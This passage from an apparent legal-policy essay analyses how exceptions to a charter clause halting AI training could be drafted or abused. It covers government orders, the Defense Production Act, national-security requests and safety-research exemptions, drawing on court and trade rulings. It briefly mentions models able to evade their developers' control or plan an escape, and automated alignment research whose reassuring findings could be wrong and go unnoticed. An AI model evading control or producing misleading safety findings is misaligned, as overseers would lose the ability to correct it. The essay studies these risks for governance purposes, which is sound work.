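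A stockholder might answer that section 124 concerns a company's power to act, while a stop clause restricts what its directors may do with that power. No court has considered how the section applies to a stop clause. A drafter can reduce the risk by forbidding the company to sign, during a halt, any contract that it could perform only through prohibited training. A stockholder could then sue over the signing itself if the company announced its plans in time. The charter should also state that a contractual duty is never a requirement of "applicable law".

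### Laws that demand a result

A company can also stretch the exception without signing anything, because many laws require a result and leave the method to the company. Suppose a court orders a company that has halted training to stop its chatbot from revealing a person's private medical history. The company could comply by retraining the underlying model on data that leaves out the history, but it could also filter the chatbot's answers or take the product offline.

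If the exception covers training "required by" law, a judge should ask whether the company could have complied lawfully without training. It nearly always could, by taking the product offline. The company would object that this is absurdly expensive when a week of retraining would solve the problem, and a judge might sympathise. But a judge who read "required" as "reasonably needed in order to comply" would let a small legal problem justify a large training run.

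Foreign law makes a legal-compliance exception easier to invoke. A company that sells its models in eighty countries is subject to eighty sets of laws, and "applicable law" includes all of them. If one small country required chatbots to meet a new technical standard by a certain date, the company could say that it had to retrain its main model, even though it could instead leave that market until the halt ended. The drafter should specify whether the company must withdraw a product before it may train, because otherwise a judge will have to decide how much inconvenience amounts to necessity.

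### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The federal government's most plausible tool for ordering an AI company to train is the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) examined the act in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

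Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before those of other customers. This power is well established, and the government uses it regularly for defence purchases, including software. If applied to a halted AI company, it could require the company to give the government priority access to its existing models. That would not conflict with the specimen clause, which lets the company keep running models it has already trained.

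Title I also lets the president require a company to accept and perform contracts, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defence. These words might be broad enough to cover training, but the government has seldom tested them. Rozenshtein cites former judge James Baker's finding that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

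The main dispute is whether the Act can force a company to provide something it doesn't already make. Baker reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. He argues that Congress would have had to grant this power clearly, and did not. The Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine supports his view, because it makes judges sceptical when an agency claims vast power from unclear wording. A federal regulation also lets a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

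Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model sold on different terms. But the Act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item, and the government could argue that this covers training. Forcing a company to train a model that violates its values might also breach the First Amendment, if choosing how to train a model is a form of expression. Courts have not settled that question.

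Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* quotes an expert, Dodge, who said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. A company whose charter had halted training could raise a similar objection, supported by an outside evaluator's certificate. The objection might still fail, because the Act explicitly grants power over private industry and judges often defer to the president on national defence.

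The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes another limit. Before controlling "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Because this condition applies to general distribution, it might not limit a single order to one AI company. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would confine the priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill had no Senate companion as of August.

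Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. The next month, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration planned to use the Act's funding to raise fuel production. This suggests that at least some of the powers survived, but it is weak evidence about whether the president can compel an AI company to train.

### Immunity under section 707

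A company that refuses to obey an order under the Act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore thinks Anthropic would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can suspend a government order within days. A company whose charter had halted its training would probably do the same. If the judge refused, the company would have to start training while its lawsuit continued.

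Section 707 of the Act shields a company in this position from liability for damages or penalties for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later declares the order invalid. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the section, under its United States Code number, among the few that do not expire with the rest. Directors who obeyed an order to train would therefore have a strong defence against a stockholder's claim for money, whether or not the charter had an exception.

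The section does not mention injunctions. If a judge struck down the order after six weeks, a stockholder could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the run, and section 707 would not be a defense, because the company would no longer have an order to comply with. The company might rely on the word "indirectly" to keep going, arguing that it had already bought the computing time or that stopping would waste the work it had done under the order. Those are consequences of having complied, but they don't give the company a legal duty to continue.

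Section 707 also reduces the company's incentive to resist an order. If the directors want to train anyway, a doubtful order gives them a reason to do so, and Section 707 protects them from damages if a court later finds the order unlawful. They might not even ask for a restraining order. An exception in the charter would make it easier still to go along with the order, because it would also remove the stockholders' claim for breach. The exception should therefore at least require that the company promptly challenged the order.

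### The export controls on Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026. The directive required it to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

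The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it considered the problem minor. It said the directive fell short of the transparent, fair process it thought the law should provide, but it disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported shortly after midnight that they were offline. According to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls about two and a half weeks later without ever explaining them.

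*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation. But if Anthropic had been under a halt from a stop clause in June, it could have obeyed both the clause and the directive without an exception.

Suppose the halted company decides that the quickest way to get its models back on sale is to retrain them so that the bypass no longer works, and tells its stockholders that the retraining is "required by applicable law" because the government will not lift the directive otherwise. The exception for legal compliance would not cover this retraining, because the directive requires only that the company suspend access, which it can do in an evening. Getting the directive lifted is a commercial aim, even if hundreds of millions of people want the product back. The company would have to rely on the specimen's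 separate exception for security repairs and convince the Evaluator that the training was necessary.

A company may also do more than an order requires, as Anthropic did. The directive covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans as well. That precaution was reasonable and involved no training. But if the government ordered a company to produce a model that could detect a certain kind of cyberattack, the same caution could lead the company to train a much larger model than necessary. An exception for government orders should therefore cover only the minimum training needed to satisfy the order.

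### The unpublished review framework

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The review is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes this passage and argues that the administration has created one anyway.

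The administration finished a framework for these reviews in early August but kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not released it. In October, the policy analyst Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

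Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, thinks the framework is voluntary in name only, because the export controls showed developers what the government could do to them. He may be right about the pressure, but pressure does not make a voluntary review a legal duty, so a charter exception for training "required by applicable law" would not apply. The stockholder's best evidence that the review is voluntary would be the executive order's own disclaimer.

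A looser exception could cover it, but the secrecy would then become a serious problem. The company might tell stockholders that the framework calls for another round of training before the government will finish its review, and they could not check whether this was true. If they sued, the company would normally have to prove that the exception applied, and a judge could read the framework in private. But most stockholders would never sue, because they would have to decide whether to do so without knowing what the framework says.

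### Three wordings compared

The table shows whether three possible exceptions would let a halted company train.

| Situation | "compelled by a final binding order" | "required by applicable law" | "to comply with government directives or guidance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A court has upheld an order to train, and no appeal remains | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agency has ordered training, and the company is challenging the order | Not yet | Yes, if the order is valid | Yes |
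| The company signed a government supply contract during the halt | No | Arguable | Probably, if the agency tells it to deliver |
| A law demands a result that the company could achieve by retraining or by withdrawing a product | No | Arguable | Probably, if an official recommends retraining |
| A voluntary review framework calls for more training | No | No | Yes |

"Compelled by a final binding order" is the strictest of the three. "Order" rules out general laws and contracts, "binding" rules out requests, and "compelled" means the company has no other way to obey. "Final" is the difficult word, because an agency's order usually takes effect long before the last appeal is over. In the meantime, a valid order would still override the charter, as it would without the exception, but the directors would have to guess whether the order was valid. They could face criminal penalties if they refused,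 and they would breach the charter if they obeyed an order that turned out to be unlawful.

A drafter could write the exception to cover any binding order to train that is in force, provided that the company has asked a court to suspend the order and stops training as soon as the court grants the request. Directors could then obey the government without guessing whether the order would hold up in court, but they could not use an order they welcomed as a reason to keep training without contesting it.

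"Required by applicable law" sounds equally strict, but it leaves the company room to argue over whether contracts and foreign laws count, and whether it must choose a way of complying that is inconvenient. Adding "as the board determines in good faith" would loosen this exception as much as it loosens those for security repairs or fiduciary duty.

The third wording, "to comply with government directives or guidance", barely restricts the company. Guidance is often only advice, and "to comply with" describes the company's reason for training, whether or not the training is required. Three days after the executive order, President Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The memorandum doesn't order any developer to do anything, but under this wording a halted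 company could cite it as a reason to train its next model, and officials might be happy to agree.

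## Exceptions for national-security requests

Governments often get what they want from companies by asking. A drafter who expects such requests may add a sentence to paragraph 3 of the specimen: "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training that a national-security agency of the United States requests." This concedes much more than an exception for government orders does, though it looks like a small extension of one.

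A company must obey a binding order but can decline a request, so if it trains in response to a request, its directors have chosen to do so. The exception therefore lets directors choose to train during a halt, provided that an official has asked.

The company may also have prompted the official to ask. AI developers and security agencies talk often. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its Mythos model before offering it to outside users, and it kept in frequent contact with them afterwards. Such meetings are not improper, but if a halted company's staff mention at one that their next model would be far better at catching foreign hackers, an official may well reply that the agency would like to have it. The company would then have a national-security request, even though everyone had spoken honestly.

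An official may also classify the request. The company could then commit a crime by showing the request to a stockholder who doubts it exists.

### Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, once treated polite government requests much like orders. Starting in 1965, Eastern Air Lines agreed to take 99 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which became part of McDonnell Douglas in 1967. Ninety arrived late, by an average of 80 days. Eastern sued and won about $24.5 million at trial. The contracts excused delays beyond the seller's control, including those due to "any act of government, governmental priorities, allocation regulations or orders", and McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War for the delays.

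Judge Ainsworth (1976), in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, describes how the government had put military work first. Under the Defense Production Act, airliners and military aircraft had the same priority rating. In late 1965 the Pentagon tried to remove the airliners' rating but backed down after the industry protested. In return, it expected manufacturers to favour particular military orders when it asked. The official in charge of priorities called this a "voluntary agreement" in a 1966 letter. Officials also told individual firms that they would receive a formal directive if they resisted. The head of a landing-gear company testified that serving Douglas first would have been better for business, but that he had no way to do it.

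The trial judge had told the jury that only formal ratings and directives could excuse a delay. The Fifth Circuit reversed. Ainsworth held that where real compulsion exists, a supplier may comply with a government request "no matter how informally presented or politely phrased". He reasoned that a stricter rule would punish firms that cooperated promptly and reward those that made the military wait for paperwork. He also held that these informal requests counted as orders under section 707 of the Act, so the section's immunity applied. McDonnell Douglas got a new trial, but the ruling excused only delays caused by the government's policy, and Eastern still blamed the delays on bad management.

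The court applied California law to the sale of aircraft, so the decision doesn't bind a Delaware judge interpreting a charter. A halted company could still cite it to argue that an exception for "government orders" includes a request backed by a credible threat. A drafter can prevent that argument by defining an order as a written command that identifies the law making it binding.

An exception for "requests" goes well beyond what the Fifth Circuit approved. McDonnell Douglas needed to show compulsion, and its suppliers could show it because they had acted against their own commercial interests. A halted AI company that wants to train would be acting in its own interests by complying with a request, and if the charter covers requests, it doesn't have to prove compulsion. The court also held that an event listed by name in the contract excuses a delay even if the seller foresaw it, so a company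 could rely on a request it had been expecting for months. Eastern's contracts at least required a cause beyond the seller's control, and a drafter who adds "requests" to a stop clause without a similar condition gives up that protection too.

### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon put Anthropic under severe pressure but never gave it a binding order to change its product. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those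 two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

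Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, one of Hegseth's under secretaries, who was still negotiating with Amodei, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

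Because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. Axios' *Trump administration appeals Anthropic ruling* (2026) reported the administration's appeal in April. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk.

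The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

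The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Congress may also intervene. As of July, a defence bill would have stopped the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

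Anthropic was free to refuse, but refusing was expensive. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, calling this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

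The argument was about how the Pentagon could use a model, not about whether Anthropic would train one. But a company that has halted training could face the same pressure to resume it. Anthropic can't update a deployed Claude model the way other companies update software. It has to train a replacement, so an official who wants a model to do something new may be asking for a training run. An exception for national-security requests would then expose the directors to that pressure, much as a fiduciary out does, because they could no longer reply that the charter forbids the training.

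If Anthropic had given in on 27 February, it probably could not have shown later that it had no choice. It would have had a respectable argument based on Eastern and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. But in Eastern, Ainsworth thought resistance by the aircraft suppliers would have been futile because the officials plainly had the power to issue the directives they were holding back, whereas lawyers disagree about whether the Act could force Anthropic to remove its restrictions. The prospect of losing a customer, even a very large one, would not have taken away Anthropic's choice either.

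### "Which it considers necessary"

A drafter could go further and exempt "training which the corporation considers necessary for national security". Lawyers call an exception self-judging if it applies whenever the party relying on it considers that it does. The best-known ruling on such wording comes from international trade law.

In 2016 Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and other countries. Russia relied on a treaty exception that lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including a war or "other emergency in international relations". It argued that a WTO panel could not review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, agreed on that point.

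In Russia – Traffic in Transit (2019), a WTO panel reviewed Russia's use of the national-security exception over Russia's objection, and Russia won. The panel made its own finding that an emergency had existed since 2014. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, as long as Russia did so in good faith and explained them clearly enough. It then checked only that the restrictions were plausibly connected to those interests, and left Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

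This is a lenient test, but a government can fail it. In 2020 another panel, applying a similar exception, accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency but found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster that copied a Qatari company's sports channels.

These rulings don't bind a Delaware judge, and they concern states judging their own security. An AI company that invoked the charter exception would be judging the country's security, which is not its job, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer. A judge would probably treat "considers necessary" much like "determines in good faith".

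The panel's reading of the exception is more useful. It applied the self-judging words only to necessity, so the panel could still examine whether the listed circumstances existed. The charter wording above lists no circumstances, so a judge would have little to examine except the directors' honesty. If the charter exception applied only "during an armed attack on the United States", the judge could at least decide whether there was an attack.

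Replacing "the corporation" with "the Secretary of Defense" would improve the clause by taking the judgment away from the directors, but the secretary has no duty to preserve the halt, and American judges hesitate to question national-security decisions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three D.C. Circuit judges asked at the hearing whether they could legally second-guess Secretary Hegseth at all.

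Requiring written reasons helps a little because it gives courts something concrete to test. The statute in the California case requires the secretary to state in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and to notify committees of Congress. Hegseth's letter to Anthropic included the required statements, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. In the parallel case, however, the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

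### When the request is classified

A company normally has to prove that an exception applies. If the request is classified, the company may have the proof but be unable to use it, and some of its directors may lack the security clearance to read the document they are relying on.

The US Supreme Court faced a contract dispute of this kind in General Dynamics v. United States (2011). The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12. When they fell behind, it cancelled the contract in 1991 and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion. The companies replied that the government had caused the delays by not sharing what it already knew about stealth technology. Testing that defence would have required a court to examine military secrets, and the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep such evidence out of court. The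 justices unanimously left both sides where they had stood when the lawsuit began, so the Navy could not recover its money and the companies could not collect the further $1.2 billion they claimed.

Leaving the parties where they stand, as the court did in *General Dynamics*, would favour a company that is already training when a stockholder sues, because the run could finish. But *General Dynamics* probably wouldn't apply. The court was working out a remedy for government contracts, and it reasoned that parties to a secret weapons project accept the risk that no court can settle their disputes. A pension fund that buys shares in an AI company has not accepted that risk. Also, only the government can claim the state-secrets privilege, so a company can't establish it by telling the judge that its request is secret.

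If the government claimed the privilege, the judge would ordinarily exclude the secret evidence and decide the case on the rest. The company would then lose, because it could not prove that the government had made the request. But some federal courts have dismissed lawsuits when secrecy deprived the defendant of a valid defence, and a dismissal would let the training continue.

A charter cannot override the state-secrets privilege, but it can make the exception depend on something that isn't secret. For example, the exception could apply only after an outside reviewer with a security clearance has read the request and published a certificate. A judge would then need to know only whether the certificate exists. Without one, the company has no valid defence, so secrecy cannot have prevented it from presenting one.

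### Halting while authoritarian states continue

All these precautions are based on the assumption that training during a halt is the main danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sees another danger, that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. This is part of why he considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development. He also points to AI's benefits and thinks it can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The same essay proposes laws to slow the frontier down, so he isn't arguing for a race.

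The argument for an exception is most persuasive in an emergency. If a hostile state were weeks away from an AI system that could shut down American power grids, and only the halted company could build a defence in time, a charter that forbade the company to help would protect nobody. The Secretary of Defense might know this from intelligence that neither the Evaluator nor the directors had seen.

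The risk of losing the American lead over China is a less persuasive reason for a general exception. A stop clause halts one company, and the United States does not lose its lead while other American developers keep working. Under the specimen clause, a halt begins because a model can evade the company's control. A more capable model with the same defect might be useless against a foreign rival, or more dangerous to the country that built it. The case for an exception is stronger if the trigger is a model's ability to help build biological weapons, because the company may be able to control such a model and supply it only to the government.

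In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about pausing. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. He thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so his plan depends heavily on a deal.

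Critics of a request exception argue that a halt means little if any friendly official can end it with an email. Even an honest official might send one, because people who work in defence are supposed to want better tools and nobody will blame them for weakening a company's charter. Officials can also misjudge what national security needs, as Hegseth's two threats to Anthropic suggest. Critics can add that if the need is real and the law allows compulsion, the government can issue an order, which would override the charter without any exception.

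That last point is strong, but it is unclear whether the government can compel training at all, and a court might take weeks to decide. The government might therefore be unable to compel training in time for some emergencies, so there is a reasonable case for a very narrow exception. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training, but only through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". An official who asks a company to train during a halt should have to follow a process at least as careful.

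### A narrower exception

The drafter could replace the broad sentence about requests with this one:

> Paragraph 2 does not apply to training that the Secretary of Defense has requested in a signed letter, if the Reviewer has certified that the letter is genuine, that the corporation did not seek it, and that no existing model would serve its purpose. This exception lasts for sixty days from the date of the letter.

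Because the exception names a single office, the company cannot look through thousands of officials for one willing to sign. The secretary must sign the letter and so take personal responsibility for it. A drafter could also require a copy to go to the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon, which can read classified documents and have their own reasons to ask questions.

The Reviewer would be an outsider with a security clearance, such as a retired judge, whom the Evaluator chooses before any halt begins. The Reviewer would read the letter and the company's earlier messages to the Pentagon in a secure room, and publish only the certificate. This would make it much harder for the company to hide that it had invited the request, although a hint made in conversation would leave no record.

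The arrangement is weak because the Reviewer's clearance comes from the same government that wants the training. Officials could delay or withdraw the clearance, or refuse to hand over the letter. Under this wording, the company would then have no certificate and the halt would continue, though the government could still try to issue an order.

A court should enforce the expiry date, as the court in ThoughtWorks enforced a one-year limit. If sixty days is too short, the secretary can write again and the Reviewer can reassess the facts. The limit has to apply to the training, as it does here, not just to the decision to begin. Otherwise, the company could start a year-long run on the fifty-ninth day.

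## Exemptions for safety research

A drafter might add this sentence to paragraph 3 of the specimen: "Paragraph 2 does not apply to training for purposes of safety research." This exemption has a stronger justification than any of the others, because a halt is supposed to give safety work more time. It is also the easiest to stretch to cover everything an AI company does. A halted company could call its next training run safety research, and it would then not need a letter from the Secretary of Defense.

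### Why a halt may need some training

To end a halt under paragraph 5, the company's researchers have to find a reliable way to control the model that caused it. They can do much of this without training anything, by studying the model's internal workings, testing it for dangerous behaviour and building better monitoring. They can also experiment on models small enough to stay under the threshold.

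Eventually, though, researchers will want to try a promising method on the model itself, which usually requires more training. Paragraph 2 forbids any further training on a model that large, and the exception for security repairs helps only if customers already use the model. Without a further exemption, the halt could block the safety research needed to lift it. Small models are also poor substitutes in some experiments. If a model is too weak to plan an escape, researchers cannot use it to test whether their method would stop a stronger one.

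Even people who want a very long halt expect research to continue during it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades. One condition they suggest for lifting it is a strong field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record, built over years, of solving alignment problems.

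### How safety work overlaps with capability work

AI developers tend to see frontier training as part of safety work. Anthropic's founders reportedly tied leading on safety to leading in technology and sales. OpenAI once had a team whose goal was to automate alignment research, which Scher and colleagues describe as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment team too. A company that plans to automate alignment research always has a safety reason to want a more capable model, because it could use the model for that research.

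The techniques overlap as well. To teach models what people want, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives some support to the argument for automation. AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while largely preserving the models' general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, although the researchers had at most eight hours and could not refine their methods after seeing results. The agents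 did no better when they started with the researchers' ideas.

In a lawsuit over a safety-research exemption, both sides could cite this study. The company would argue that if AI agents already do better alignment research than people, a more capable agent should do better still, so training one counts as safety research. A stockholder could reply that the agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed on, which suggests that much safety research can be done on smaller models. The stockholder could add that the same agents would be doing ordinary capability research if they were given programming tests to improve on instead of honesty tests.

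The company's argument also depends on the kind of problem. The study covered failures that public benchmarks already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguer tasks, where people find it hard to judge an AI system's work. Automated research on those tasks could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. During a halt, a company might train a powerful AI researcher under the exemption and give the Evaluator the AI's reassuring findings about the original model. If the findings were wrong and nobody noticed, the Evaluator might end the halt because of them.

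Scher and colleagues also point out that a more capable system would have a better chance of solving alignment, but building it adds to the danger. A stronger model trained by similar methods may well share the defect that caused the halt.

The company's directors could honestly believe that their next flagship model is the best available tool for safety research, and an exemption based only on their purpose would then cover training it.

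### Whaling for purposes of scientific research

An international court has decided what counts as scientific research under an exception to a moratorium. The International Whaling Commission has banned commercial whaling since the mid-1980s, but the whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever conditions the government "thinks fit". Japan issued permits for a programme called JARPA II, which planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year in the Antarctic, and the meat went on sale in Japan.

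In May 2010, Australia sued Japan over its whaling, and the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The court held that a government issuing a permit chooses its conditions, but that the government's own view does not settle whether the whales are being killed for research. A WTO panel similarly held in the Russian transit case that the self-judging words "which it considers necessary" applied to only part of the exception.

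The court accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research. It separately assessed whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research by examining whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test did not require the judges to define science or determine Japanese officials' real motives.

Japan had done little to find out whether non-lethal methods would work. Its target for minke whales was about twice that of the previous programme, and the court found the reasons for the increase unclear. Catches fell far below the target, to 103 minke whales in the 2012–13 season, yet Japan maintained that the research could still succeed, which suggested it had never needed so many. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. The programme also had no end date, and the court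 thought a time frame with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate.

A judge could examine an AI company's "safety run" in much the same way, asking whether the researchers could have used an existing model, why an experiment on deception needs 10^26 operations and not 10^25, when the run will end, and what the last one produced. A stockholder could win based on the answers without proving that anyone had lied, which makes this test much more useful than one based on the directors' good faith.

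*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* objected that the whaling commission's scientific committee, not the court, should evaluate a research plan. A Delaware judge might be similarly reluctant to evaluate one, and could cite ThoughtWorks as a reason to defer to the company's experts. Yusuf also thought the majority's reasoning was seriously flawed because it called the programme scientific research but denied that its permits were for purposes of scientific research, especially as the majority accepted that the programme was not commercial. This second objection is less persuasive, because a programme can do some real science and still kill many more whales than the science requires.

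The ruling interprets a treaty and does not bind Delaware courts, so a drafter who wants its test should write it into the charter. The charter could exempt only training "whose design and scale are reasonable in relation to a safety-research objective that the corporation has published in advance". It should also require the company to justify the design. The whaling commission's *Resolution 2014-5* notes that the court looked to the government issuing the permits to explain the objective basis for its decision.

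The judgment came almost four years after Australia sued, and Japan kept whaling in the meantime. The ruling led Japan to replace JARPA II with a smaller research programme, which began in the Antarctic in late 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI company that loses a similar case could redesign its training run and try again, and the first model might already exist by then.

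The court also held that selling the meat did not by itself disqualify the whaling from the exception. A stop clause should be stricter and forbid the company from selling a model trained under the exemption, using it in products, or training other models on its outputs. A company that wants the model only for research loses little under this condition.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

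In October 2014 the United States government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a virus more dangerous. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said the pause covered projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily among mammals. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

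Under this wording, the pause depended on an experiment's likely result, so a scientist could not avoid the pause by explaining that the work would help develop vaccines. But the head of a funding agency could let research proceed if it was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The pause did not cover tests on naturally occurring viruses unless scientists could reasonably expect the tests to make the viruses more dangerous.

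NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. HHS said that NIH wrote to the lead scientists and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their work. NIH then discussed the experiments with them. Minutes of the government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2014), record that officials made these assessments case by case, using the results of earlier studies. Press reports at the end of the pause put the final total at 21 projects, ten of which had received exceptions.

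So nearly half of the projects went ahead under a test that sounds demanding, though this doesn't mean that officials abused it. Some of the work on MERS, for instance, aimed to produce laboratory animals for testing treatments for a disease that was then killing people. But the officials who granted the exceptions led the agencies that had chosen to fund the research, and they had reason to think it valuable. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS announced a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them.

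A later pause exposed a different weakness, in how projects reach the decision-maker. In 2025 an executive order required NIH to identify dangerous gain-of-function research. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had used their own judgment to "inappropriately" shorten a list of possible projects they had drawn up. NIH's principal deputy director ordered them to hand over the full list. The staff may have been right about the science, and the statement gives only the leadership's side. Still, if the people closest to the research choose which projects the decision-maker sees, they make many of the decisions. A stop clause should require the company to submit every safety run above the threshold, including those its engineers consider obviously exempt.

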